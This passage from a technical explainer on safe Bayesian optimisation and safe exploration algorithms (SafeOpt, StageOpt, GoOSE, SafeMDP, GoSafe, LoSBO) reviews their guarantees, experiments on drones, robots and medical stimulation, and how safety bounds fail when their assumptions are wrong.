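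This rule still produces a rough order. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes it for a drone with 10,000 candidate pairs of controller settings. The algorithm first stayed close to the initial controller to establish a small safe region, then spaced its trials more coarsely to enlarge that region, and finally sampled finely around the best settings. An ordinary optimiser would have started in the corner of the range where uncertainty was greatest, with a controller that made the drone unstable. The researchers also had to set the threshold below the initial controller's performance, because the algorithm cannot certify the neighbours of a seed setting that has no margin.

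The 30 safe flights were a single run with one drone making one kind of movement. The safety function was the drone's performance over five seconds, which is only a proxy for not crashing. A method that fails in one run out of five would still have an 80 per cent chance of a safe first run. Engineers have since used SafeOpt and its variants on rotational drives, pendulums and legged robots. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* notes that most practical applications fix the multiplier β at a value such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the theoretical guarantee.

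SafeOpt's rule can work poorly when performance and safety are in different units, such as gripping force and comfort. If performance varies ten times as much as safety, the widest intervals will mostly concern performance, and expansion will be delayed. StageOpt avoids this problem because it never compares the two. It also lets doctors ask only about comfort in the first phase and start measuring grip in the second. But if a StageOpt run has to end during expansion, the user may be left without a good setting, whereas SafeOpt looks for one from the start.

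Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt and SafeOpt on functions drawn at random from Gaussian processes, over a grid of 25 × 25 settings. The safety functions had a tenth of the performance function's amplitude. They tested three versions of the problem: one with a single safety function, one with three, and one with a single safety function and performance known only through comparisons between successive trials. For each version, they drew 30 combinations of functions and ran both algorithms on each combination for 100 rounds from each of 10 random seeds. StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best setting sooner, although the results were sometimes close. Because the functions came from the same kind of model that both algorithms assume, the experiment does not test what happens when the kernel is wrong. The published results include performance and the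 size of the safe set, but not the number of unsafe trials.

### Ten weeks with one patient

The gripping experiment tested StageOpt on one patient over 10 weeks, in 564 trials that each used one fixed pattern of stimulation. StageOpt chose the patterns, using comparisons between trials to estimate how well each one restored grip. The researchers set the frequency and amplitude separately, by exhaustive search over a narrow range.

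StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern. After about 400 trials, by which time the physicians judged the expansion complete, its patterns clearly outperformed the best one they had chosen. If the trials were evenly spaced, the patient waited about seven weeks for that improvement because StageOpt completed the expansion first.

The experiment had one patient and no comparison group, so it cannot show how often the method would succeed or cause harm in other people. It also cannot separate the effect of better patterns from that of ten weeks of practice. The researchers compared later results with a single fixed level for the physicians' best pattern, which assumes a constant response. If the patient's grip was improving anyway, the later patterns would have looked better than they were.

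### Testing only what the task needs

Learning the whole safe region can waste trials. Suppose the best setting on the dial is 4. The first expansion certifies everything up to 5, but StageOpt would still take the slow steps at 5, 6.2 and 6.6. Trials near the edge also have the least margin, so they would be the first to cause harm if the bound were wrong.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, raised the objection about waste and proposed GoOSE, short for goal-oriented safe exploration. GoOSE works as an add-on to an ordinary optimiser that takes no account of safety:

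1. The optimiser proposes a setting x* from the *optimistic set*, which contains everything that might still prove reachable if the safety function were as high as its upper bounds allow.
2. If x* is already in the safe set, the system tries it.
3. Otherwise GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings by their usefulness for reaching x*, for example by the length of the path from each one to x*. It finds the highest-ranked setting that a single trial might certify, and tries the most uncertain expander that could certify it.
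4. GoOSE repeats the third step until x* joins the safe set or drops out of the optimistic set. If x* drops out, the optimiser proposes another setting.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe whatever ranking the user chooses. A bad ranking only adds trials, and the limit on their number still has the same form as the limit for full expansion. If the ranking treats all settings as equally useful, GoOSE explores the whole region, as earlier methods do.

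In tests on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two variables, GoOSE approached the best safe setting faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The difference was larger with two variables, where the safe region has a longer boundary and more of that boundary is irrelevant to the task. However, these tests used the same function for performance and safety, so the best setting also had the largest safety margin. This suits GoOSE, which avoids unnecessary exploration at the boundary.

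A second experiment simulated a Mars rover that had to find a route between two points without crossing slopes steeper than 25 degrees (the real rover's limit was 30). Across 64 scenarios built from terrain data for 16 places on Mars, GoOSE found its first safe route with 30 per cent of the measurements needed by an earlier algorithm that explored without a goal. Another goal-directed method, SEO, needed 38 per cent. SEO's exploration cost, a measure of travel, was 0.7 per cent of the earlier algorithm's, against 12.7 per cent for GoOSE, but SEO could not guarantee finding a safe route where one existed. All these tests used a constant multiplier of 3 instead of the one in the theorem.

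### Choosing trials by what they reveal

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all pick the setting with the widest interval from some list. A wide interval means that the model knows little about that setting, but a reading there may reveal little about whether other settings are safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, measure the second quantity directly. If the model gives setting z a probability p of being unsafe, the uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

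H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at p = ½ and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. For each pair of a certified setting x and another setting z, the ISE algorithm calculates how much a reading at x would lower H(z) on average. It then tries the x from the pair with the largest average drop.

Suppose p = ½ at z and readings have almost no noise. By the approximation used in ISE, a reading at a setting x removes about 55 per cent of the entropy at z on average if the values at x and z have a correlation of 0.9, but only about an eighth if the correlation is 0.5. If the noise variance at x equals the model's variance there, the reduction at a correlation of 0.9 falls to about 22 per cent. StageOpt's selection rule ignores differences in noise, so it can run many trials in a noisy region when a less noisy one would be more informative.

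ISE also needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a finite list of settings. Such a list grows quickly with the number of parameters. With 100 values for each parameter, as in the quadrotor experiment, two parameters give 10,000 settings and five give 10 billion. Lee and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering*, identify this as a difficulty for SafeOpt and GoOSE in continuous chemical processes. They compared four methods on the William Otto reactor, a standard benchmark in the field, not on a working plant. ISE searches a continuous range directly, and the 2022 paper includes an example with five parameters. However, its search is harder in that it covers x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions of the original problem.

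On 100 random functions of two variables, with 100 rounds each, ISE certified at least as much of the range as the best version of StageOpt. StageOpt's results depended heavily on the chosen Lipschitz constant. ISE used a multiplier of 2, which Bottero and colleagues say gives safety for each iteration but not jointly for the whole run.

The 2022 theorem on ISE's progress is weaker than StageOpt's. It shows that if the safe set stops growing, uncertainty inside it eventually vanishes, but it does not establish how much of the safe region the algorithm will have certified. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) proves that ISE eventually certifies everything reachable, with "reachable" defined using the model's intervals. The proof requires a finite list of settings, so it does not cover the continuous searches that are ISE's main advantage.

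The 2024 paper also returns to mixing expansion with optimisation. It adds a second measure, the information a reading gives about the best safe performance, and each round uses whichever measure is larger. Like Turchetta and colleagues, the researchers argue that finding the best setting often does not require knowing the whole safe region. They concede that their rule works best when performance and safety share a scale, the same limitation that led to StageOpt's separate phases. In tests on 50 pairs of random functions, the new algorithm violated the threshold hundreds of times less often than a search without safety limits. It still violated the threshold occasionally, even though the functions came from the model it assumed.

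### When each trial takes a day

The order of trials matters most where trials are slow. In a mobile phone network, measuring the effect of a new antenna setting can take a day, because operators often rely on daily performance totals. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a 2026 paper from Ericsson, reduces the number of early trials by reusing data from another network. Before tuning one antenna parameter, the algorithm finds the network whose behaviour on another parameter was most similar and copies ten data points from it. SafeOpt's usual selection rule then chooses the trials that follow.

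The researchers simulated 15 networks, using five city maps at three levels of traffic, and tuned the antennas' tilt and beamwidth. They ran 60 iterations from each of 10 safe starting points. The safety function was the number of users with an acceptable signal. With data from a similar network, the algorithm found the best tilt about seven iterations sooner than SafeOpt alone, which would save a week in a live network. For beamwidth, the two methods' results overlapped heavily. Data from dissimilar networks neither sped up nor slowed the search.

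Besides saving time, borrowed data can give the algorithm more places to start. In one example, it created three separate safe regions before the first new trial, so the algorithm could start on both sides of an unsafe gap. The safety certificates in those regions depended on the other network being similar enough. The experiments do not show how reliable such certificates are, because they were designed to measure speed rather than how often settings were unsafe. The researchers also scaled each function in the simulation using its true minimum and maximum, which a real operator would not know.

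### Dose escalation in cancer trials

Phase I cancer trials also approach an unknown limit cautiously. They look for the *maximum tolerated dose* of a treatment, the dose at which a chosen share of patients, often a third, would suffer toxicity severe enough to limit treatment. In *Cancer Phase I Clinical Trials* (1998), Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed *dose escalation with overdose control*. Doctors begin with a prior belief about the maximum tolerated dose and update it after each patient's result. The next patient receives the highest dose whose posterior probability of exceeding the maximum is at most a fixed cap, usually 25 per cent.

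Their example was a trial of the drug 5-fluorouracil, combined with fixed amounts of two other drugs. The lowest dose was 140 milligrams per square metre of body surface, which earlier patients had tolerated, and the doctors expected the maximum to be below 425. They set the acceptable rate of severe toxicity at one third and the cap at 25 per cent. If every maximum between 140 and 425 were equally likely, the rule would permit a dose of 140 + 0.25 × 285, or about 211. Results without severe toxicity at higher doses would then raise the permitted dose, and toxic reactions would lower it.

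The lowest dose acts as the seed set, and the assumption that toxicity rises with dose largely takes the place of a Lipschitz constant. The cap is far more permissive than SafeOpt's δ, however, because it applies to each patient separately, while δ covers the whole run. In a trial of 20 patients, the cap allows up to five expected overdoses. Even a patient who receives exactly the maximum tolerated dose has a one-in-three chance of severe toxicity. The 25 per cent figure also depends on the prior being reasonable, while the probability in SafeOpt's theorem is over the noise alone.

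Doctors accept these risks because too low a dose can also harm the patient. Someone with advanced cancer who receives too little of a drug may suffer its side effects without any benefit. For many cancer drugs, doctors also expect the most effective dose to be close to the highest tolerable one. If they are right, raising the dose towards that limit also brings it closer to the best treatment, so a goal-directed method such as GoOSE would eliminate few trials.

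## Systems whose actions change their state

SafeOpt can choose any certified setting for its next trial, whatever happened in the last one. A rover on Mars can only drive onto neighbouring ground, and a slope that it can roll down safely may be too steep to climb again. The floor of a crater may be flat and firm, and so safe to stand on, but a rover that drives in may be unable to leave.

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety already required the system to be able to return to its starting state. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combined that requirement with SafeOpt's admission test in an algorithm, SafeMDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system that moves between states, where the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The algorithm is given the result of every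 action but not which states are safe, so its safety function g(s) applies to states instead of settings.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

SafeMDP adds a state s to the safe set S if it meets three conditions:

1. It is safe: it passes SafeOpt's admission test from some state already in S.
2. It is reachable: one action leads from a state in S to s.
3. It is returnable: some sequence of actions leads from s back into S, through states that all pass the safety test.

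The algorithm checks the return condition by working backwards from S. It first collects the states that pass the safety test and have an action leading into S. It then adds states that pass the test and have an action leading to a state already collected, and repeats this step until it finds no more.

In an invented example, a rover explores six cells in two rows, with A, B and C above D, E and F. It can drive both ways between neighbouring cells, except from E to B, because a ledge separates them and the rover can drop down it but not climb it. The rover knows where the ledge is but not how firm the ground is. Firmness is the safety function, with a threshold of 0, and it can change by at most 1 between neighbouring cells. The seed set contains A and B, and after some readings the lower bounds on firmness are 0.6 at A and 1.2 at B. B's bound is high enough to certify its neighbours C and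 E, but A's is too low to certify any other cell.

| Cell | Passes the safety test? | One move from A or B? | Certified way back? | May the rover enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | yes | yes, from B | yes, to B | yes |
| D | no | yes, from A | yes, to A | no |
| E | yes | yes, down from B | no, only through D or F | no |
| F | no | no | yes, through C | no |

SafeMDP leaves E out of the safe set, although the rover could stand there safely. If the rover now drives to C and its readings there give a lower bound of 1.1, F passes the safety test. The rover could then leave E through F to C, so E and F join the safe set in the same round. If the ground at D and F were too soft, SafeMDP would never add E.

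The theorem for SafeMDP requires that the rover can travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed set. A seed set with a single state where the rover can stay put meets this requirement. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the rover passes through is then safe, and the rover needs only a finite number of readings to certify every state that the three conditions allow at accuracy ε. The bound on the number of readings has the same form as SafeOpt's. It excludes driving time, which can be far longer than the time spent taking readings because the most uncertain expander may be on the other side of the safe set.

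Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital model of a patch of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre cells. The patch contained a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. The slope limit was 25 degrees, as in the GoOSE test. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and kept the rover out of the crater.

The researchers also ran versions that lacked one part of the algorithm. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, the algorithm used a movement model that assumed flat ground, so it calculated that the rover could return from anywhere, and the rover drove over the edge of the crater. Without expanders, the rover stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. These comparisons come from one map, so they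 cannot show how often SafeMDP would fail. The researchers also fixed β at 2 instead of the theorem's value, and had to tune the kernel to get runs that were both safe and productive.

### Actions with random outcomes

SafeMDP assumes that every action has a single, known result, but a rover on sand can skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for several possible results, each with a known probability.

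Their return condition requires each state to have an action with some chance of bringing the rover closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it out of the returnable states. On a finite grid, a rover that keeps taking such actions eventually gets back with probability 1, though it may take a long time. The researchers also tightened the condition for entering a new state by requiring every place the rover might end up during the attempt to be safe and returnable.

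In the six-cell example, suppose each sideways move in the top row has a one-in-ten chance of sliding the rover diagonally into the bottom row. In the first round, driving from B to C could then land it in F, which has no certificate, so the rover must now avoid C as well as E. It has to stay at B and take more readings until the lower bound there reaches 2, which is enough to certify the whole grid.

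The first experiment used 80 trials across eight simulated landscapes. The rover moved in the intended direction only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The comparison method was GoOSE with an added check on the next intended state. GoOSE assumes that each action has only one possible result. It reached the goal in 35 per cent of trials and violated the safety limit in the other 65 per cent. Safe Stochastic Explorer reached the goal every time without a violation.

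A second version of the algorithm handles continuous positions, but it drops the return condition because tracking sets of states in a continuous space takes too much computation. The researchers ran each method 425 times, with and without a rule that relaxes the safety bound. Whenever the algorithm cannot find a new target, the rule reduces β by 1 per cent, down to a minimum of 1.45.

| Method | Reached the goal | Violated the limit | Neither |
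|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| GoOSE, relaxed bound | 48% | 51% | under 1% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed bound | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Relaxing the bound let Safe Stochastic Explorer reach the goal in 77 more runs but also led to 13 more violations. Under the model, a state on the edge of the safe set has about a 7 per cent chance of being unsafe at β = 1.45. Even without relaxation there were 29 violations, so the method did not deliver safety with high probability here. Shinde and colleagues attribute these 29 violations mainly to poorly chosen kernel settings.

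They also simulated a robot arm that had to cross a table by pushing aside containers that looked identical but differed in weight and balance. Tipping a container by more than 18 degrees counted as unsafe. Because each container's response was not known in advance, the algorithm treated the result of each push as random. In 55 trials, a version of GoOSE adapted to this task succeeded 36 per cent of the time and violated the limit 51 per cent of the time. Safe Stochastic Explorer succeeded in 82 per cent of trials, with two violations. Setting it to assume slightly more randomness eliminated the violations but lowered the success rate to 76 per cent. A real arm later pushed past Pringles cans weighted with rocks and foam, in two layouts, without tipping any of them too far.

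### Enlarging a region of stability

A balancing robot's angle and speed vary continuously, and its controller must correct for disturbances many times a second. A controller's *region of attraction* is a set of states from which it always brings the system to its goal, such as a pole standing upright, while keeping the system within the set. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) showed how to enlarge the certified part of this region while learning how the system moves.

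Control engineers cannot follow every possible trajectory to its end, so they check single steps using a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good choice. If one step under the controller lowers v at every state with v ≤ c other than the goal, every trajectory that starts among those states stays among them and approaches the goal.

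The researchers started from a rough model of the system's motion and used a Gaussian process to learn the model's errors. This gives an upper bound uₙ(x, a) on the value of v after action a in state x. A computer can check only finitely many states, so the test covers a grid and includes a margin m for the states between grid points. A controller π passes if

uₙ(x, π(x)) < v(x) − m at every grid point with v(x) ≤ c

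The margin is proportional to the grid spacing and increases with the Lipschitz constants of the system's motion, the controller and v.

For example, suppose v is 4 at one grid point and m is 0.1, so the point passes if the upper bound on the next value of v is below 3.9. If the model predicts that v will fall to 3.5 and uncertainty adds 0.2, the upper bound is 3.7 and the point passes. If uncertainty adds 0.6, the upper bound is 4.1 and the point fails. The certified region can then include only states where v is below 4, even in directions where the controller works well.

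More data reduces the uncertainty, but data from the controller's own actions provides little information about other actions, so the system has to try some of those too. An exploratory action may raise v as long as the system is sure to land inside the certified region, because the current controller can bring it back from there. The condition is uₙ(x, a) ≤ c. If c is 3.8, the system may try an action that could raise v from 2 to at most 3.5, but not one that could raise it to 4. In each round, the algorithm tries the permitted state-action pair with the greatest uncertainty, updates the model, and looks for a controller with a larger c.

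Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction and exploration never leaves that region. Exploration also eventually covers everything that v can certify at accuracy ε, but a poor choice of v may leave much of the true region uncertified. Computing the best controller in each round is too hard, so their practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the guarantee of full exploration.

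The researchers tested the practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to stop it from falling once it leaned past a certain angle. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, a small neural network controlled the pendulum much better than the initial controller, the certified region had grown, and the pendulum had never fallen. But the safety theorem does not cover this run, because the researchers fixed β at 2. That makes the check reliable for each state separately, while stability requires v to fall at every state in the region. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables, just as SafeOpt's list of settings limits SafeOpt to few parameters.

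Later methods use learned models of motion in larger problems. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses optimistic estimates of unknown dynamics to choose what to explore and pessimistic ones to check safety limits. If a rover's data leave it unclear whether a patch of sand will hold, the algorithm treats the ground beyond as worth exploring but rejects the route across the sand. Under regularity assumptions, the paper proves that the algorithm stays safe while learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. A practical variant controls simulated robots from images.

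*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a policy trained on existing data, which serves much the same purpose as a seed set. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lowers its reward estimates and raises its cost estimates for actions where the model's uncertainty is greater. In the experiments, a larger adjustment made the algorithm satisfy its safety constraint more reliably but reduced performance.

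*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) applies SafeOpt's Lipschitz test to states and proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits is safe. The proof uses the same induction as SafeOpt's, with the added condition that the agent moves only between certified states. That condition is easy to state in a theorem but harder to meet on a real machine, because it requires knowing before each action that the machine will stay in the safe set.

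### Trying uncertified settings with a backup policy

SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap because it assumes that a trial cannot be interrupted. But a trial of a robot's controller can last several seconds, which is long enough to detect a problem and switch to another controller. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to search for separate safe regions. In the earlier dial example, settings between 7 and 9 were unsafe and the best setting was 15. If the dial adjusted a robot's controller, GoSafe could try 15 directly and switch back to a certified setting if a problem arose.

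GoSafe begins with an ordinary SafeOpt search from the robot's usual starting state. It then runs certified settings from other starting states to learn which settings can serve as safe backups in which states. It tries uncertified settings only after these two stages. If the robot reaches the border of the states that have a known backup, GoSafe switches to a suitable one. If the robot completes the trial without reaching the border, the new setting joins the safe set, and SafeOpt can explore the region around it. An interrupted trial does not prove that a setting is unsafe, so GoSafe may try the setting again after finding more backups.

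With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot stays within its safety limits throughout, even when GoSafe tries a bad setting. GoSafe can find the best setting only if the robot's path under that setting stays clear of the border of the set of states from which GoSafe can learn to rescue it. Otherwise, GoSafe will keep interrupting the trial, even if the setting is safe.

The researchers tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, which has a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. After 20 iterations of SafeOpt and 100 more to learn backups, GoSafe began trying uncertified settings and had to interrupt most of those trials. It eventually found a second safe region containing a slightly better controller, and the pole never dropped. The researchers also tested a common optimisation method that discourages unsafe trials but does not rule them out. In two runs, this method found similarly good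 controllers after 28 and 18 iterations, but it failed 10 and 7 times along the way.

### Learning backups from ordinary trials

GoSafe needs a grid of starting states to learn its backups, which becomes impractical with more than about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) does without the grid. If a robot passes through a state during a safe trial, the setting in use is also safe from that state onwards. GoSafeOpt therefore records every state measured during a safe trial, together with the setting, and can use that setting as a backup near any of those states.

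While trying an uncertified setting, GoSafeOpt compares the robot's current state x with these records. It lets the trial continue only if some recorded state xₛ, with setting aₛ, satisfies

ℓ(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ(‖x − xₛ‖ + M)

for every safety function, with the threshold at zero. Here ℓ(aₛ) is the lower confidence bound on the setting's safety, Lₓ limits how fast safety can change with the robot's state, and M is the farthest the robot's state can move between readings.

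In a simplified example, a recorded setting keeps an arm at least 6 centimetres from a wall, Lₓ is 2, and the arm can move at most half a centimetre between readings. The trial may continue while the arm is within 6/2 − 0.5 = 2.5 centimetres of the recorded state. At the next reading, the arm can be at most 3 centimetres from that state, where the backup can still keep it from going through the wall. If the rule ignored movement between readings, the arm could be 3 centimetres from the recorded state at one reading and 3.5 at the next, beyond the backup's guaranteed range.

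This method needs assumptions that SafeOpt does not. The state readings must include everything that affects the robot's future motion. If the arm has picked up a load that the sensors do not detect, a backup that worked before may fail. There must also be a known limit on how far the system can move between readings, which Sukhija and colleagues say can be hard to estimate. The safety function must depend on the worst moment of a trial, not a running total. Suppose a machine can tolerate 10 units of wear. If an uncertified setting causes 6 and the backup causes another 6, the machine exceeds its limit, although each would have been safe alone.

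Above all, the system must be able to detect danger before harm occurs. GoSafeOpt would not suit the patient with the spinal implant if a bad pattern hurt as soon as it started, because switching to another pattern could not undo the pain. Similarly, stopping an AI agent does not restore a file it has already deleted.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with six state variables, too many for GoSafe. They ran it 20 times on a simulated reaching task, with 200 iterations per run. GoSafeOpt found a second, separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best score from a full grid search, while SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controller. On average, 99.9 per cent of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, with about four failures in 4,000 trials. The failures happened while it was exploring with certified settings, not while it was relying on backups. SafeOpt had no failures,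 but it never entered the second region, where the researchers would have expected a similar failure rate.

In a harder simulation, where the arm had to follow a path, GoSafeOpt had no unsafe trials in 20 runs. The optimisation method that had failed on the pendulum performed about as well but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run. The researchers then had a real arm follow a path near a wall, in three runs of 50 iterations. GoSafeOpt interrupted trials when necessary, never violated the safety limit, and found a controller that tracked the path better than the manufacturer's.

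They acknowledge that the assumptions behind these guarantees are hard to verify in practice. They used a simulator to find suitable ranges for the kernel settings, β and the distances that trigger a backup, then refined the kernel settings and distances in controlled experiments on the real arm.

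## What happens when the assumptions behind the bound are wrong

All the methods described so far share Sukhija and colleagues' difficulty in verifying their assumptions. SafeOpt's guarantee for a whole run depends on a safe seed set, a large enough Lipschitz constant L and norm bound B, noise no worse than assumed, a safety function g that does not change, and the multiplier β from the proof. If any of these conditions fails, the theorem no longer limits the frequency of unsafe trials. Simulations can measure that frequency because the people who build them know the true g.

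### A constant in place of the proven multiplier

Most implementations fix β at 2, 3 or 4. To test how this affects safety, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* used 100 random functions of one variable on the interval from −2 to 2. Each function was a weighted sum of smooth components belonging to the squared exponential kernel, scaled to have a norm of exactly 10. The kernel's length scale was about 0.14, so the model treats values half a unit apart as almost unrelated.

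For each function, they generated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the estimate. On average, 27 per cent of the data sets failed this check. The theorem requires a multiplier equal to the norm plus a term for noise. Here that multiplier is more than 10, over five times the 2 used in the check.

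The failure rate averaged 27 per cent across functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, close to the maximum of about 45 possible for that average. For most functions, then, the interval must have failed either nearly always or hardly ever. An engineer who has seen the interval hold many times on one machine therefore has little evidence that it will hold on the next.

The researchers then ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each function. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, so that part of the range was safe and part was not. They gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10 per cent above the true maximum slope. The versions with the proven multiplier used a failure allowance δ of 0.01. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, an alternative described below.

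| Version | Unsafe runs, worst function | Unsafe runs, average | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 28.62% | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proven β, norm bound 2.5 | 13.38% | 0.86% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proven β, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proven β, norm bound 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 included an unsafe trial. No run did with the proven multiplier and the true norm. When the same multiplier formula used a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although δ allowed only 100.

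The average for that too-small norm bound is 0.86 per cent, within the allowance of 1 per cent. But the theorem's safety guarantee applies to each function separately, so looking only at the average over many functions would make the bound seem adequate when it is not. This matters to a hospital tuning one patient's implant, because it has only one function.

An average of about 4 per cent unsafe runs also helps explain why SafeOpt with a constant multiplier has a good record in single runs on real machines. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* concludes that such implementations behave cautiously but do not enforce a hard safety limit. Adjusting β by trial and error until the violations stop does not solve the problem, because the method was supposed to prevent the violations that occur during the adjustment.

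### The wrong kernel

The kernel can be wrong even if the number supplied for the norm is right. In one test, the researchers gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, which makes the model treat the function as smoother than it is. The published results for this test are inconsistent. They list violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function, whose violation rate cannot be lower than the average. Either figure is about ten times the allowed rate or more.

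The norm depends on the kernel, so changing the length scale changes a function's norm. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness 3/2, one of the kernels in these experiments, a length scale four times too long can make the norm up to eight times as large. A function that had a norm of 10 might then need a bound of 80. With the squared exponential kernel, once the assumed length scale is about 1.4 times the true one, a single bump shaped like the true kernel has an infinite norm, so no value of B is large enough.

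A length scale that was too short reduced performance more than one that was too long. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions drawn from a Matérn kernel made little difference as long as the length scale was right. Many users re-estimate the length scale during the run, but theoretical guarantees for doing so are only slowly emerging.

### Why engineers cannot supply the norm bound

There are several formulas for the RKHS norm, but an engineer can't use any of them to get an upper limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. For many kernels, the formula splits the function into waves of different frequencies and adds up their strengths, giving far more weight to fast waves than to slow ones. To use it, an engineer would have to know the strength of every wave, including those too fast to show up in any measurements.

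Other formulas use the function's exact values at a finite number of points. In general, these formulas give only a lower limit on the norm, but the safety bound needs an upper limit. They also require noise-free values of a function that nobody has fully measured.

A limit on the function's slope does not bound its norm either. Suppose a motor's output rises steadily with current, then abruptly levels off when the motor saturates. The curve is never steep, but its corner gives it an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a 2025 restatement of these findings, still says that a reliable bound cannot be obtained from established engineering knowledge "at present".

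Choosing a very large B as a precaution is difficult because nobody knows what counts as large. In the table, with B set to 20, only twice the true norm, two-thirds of the runs never started.

### Using only a slope limit and a noise limit

The alternative in the last row of the table, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. The user has to know the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at setting x, LoSBO certifies every setting x′ for which

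y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The proof is SafeOpt's, with y − E in place of the lower confidence bound. The noise cannot exceed E, so the true value at x is at least y − E. Therefore

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

and x′ is safe. The seed set is safe by assumption, so every later trial is safe too, without any failure allowance. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to try next, but a bad model can only waste trials. Users can therefore change β freely, even in the middle of a run.

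A safe setting can still look unsafe. If the threshold is 4 and readings can be off by 0.5, a setting with a true score of 4.2 may give a reading of 3.7 and trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E to 1 prevents this, because every newly certified setting then has a true score of at least 4.5, but it also shrinks the safe set. In the stimulation example, a reading of 7 at 2 mA certified currents up to 2.83 mA. With the doubled allowance, it certifies them only up to 2.67 mA.

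LoSBO had the best final performance in the table, even with this doubled allowance. Its β of 2 was far too small to give valid intervals, but the small value made it explore more aggressively without affecting safety. The absence of violations adds little to the proof, because the researchers calculated L from the true function and knew the noise limit exactly, which made violations impossible. They tested LoSBO with wrong kernels but never with a wrong L or E, the two numbers on which its safety depends.

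LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually certifying everything reachable. The researchers suspect that it would fail to explore properly on some functions, though they found none. A related algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, uses the same safety test but searches a continuous range, so they could try it on problems with up to ten adjustable quantities. On functions of one variable, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with the true norm.

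Researchers disagree about how much easier L is to obtain than B. LoSBO's designers point out that control engineers routinely work with slope limits and can derive them from physics or detailed simulations. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. But a specialist can at least assess a proposed value of L. A doctor can say whether comfort might fall by more than 3 points per milliamp, but can't judge whether the norm of the comfort function might exceed 10. The published tests of LoSBO used synthetic functions, and its designers described an application to a car's tracking controller as still in progress.

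### Estimating the norm from the readings

Tokmak and his co-authors prefer to estimate the norm during the run. The norm of the Gaussian process's estimate of g is computable, but it approaches the true norm from below as readings accumulate. Using it directly would make the safety bound too small, especially early on.

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) trained a small neural network to correct for this, and checked its output against the norms of random functions that fit the readings. Their guarantee assumes that the average norm of these functions is at least as large as the true function's norm.

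The 2025 method replaces that assumption about the average with a ranking. It draws 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings to within the noise, sorts them by norm, and sets B near the top of the list. With the researchers' settings, it can discard at most about 80 of the largest norms. If the true norm is another draw from the same distribution, it has at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding B. This holds with 99 per cent confidence, to allow for the possibility that the 1,000 functions are an unlucky sample.

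If B has a 0.9 probability of being correct and δ is 0.01, the probability that the whole run is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. The guarantee permits about one unsafe run in nine, compared with one in a hundred if B is known to be correct.

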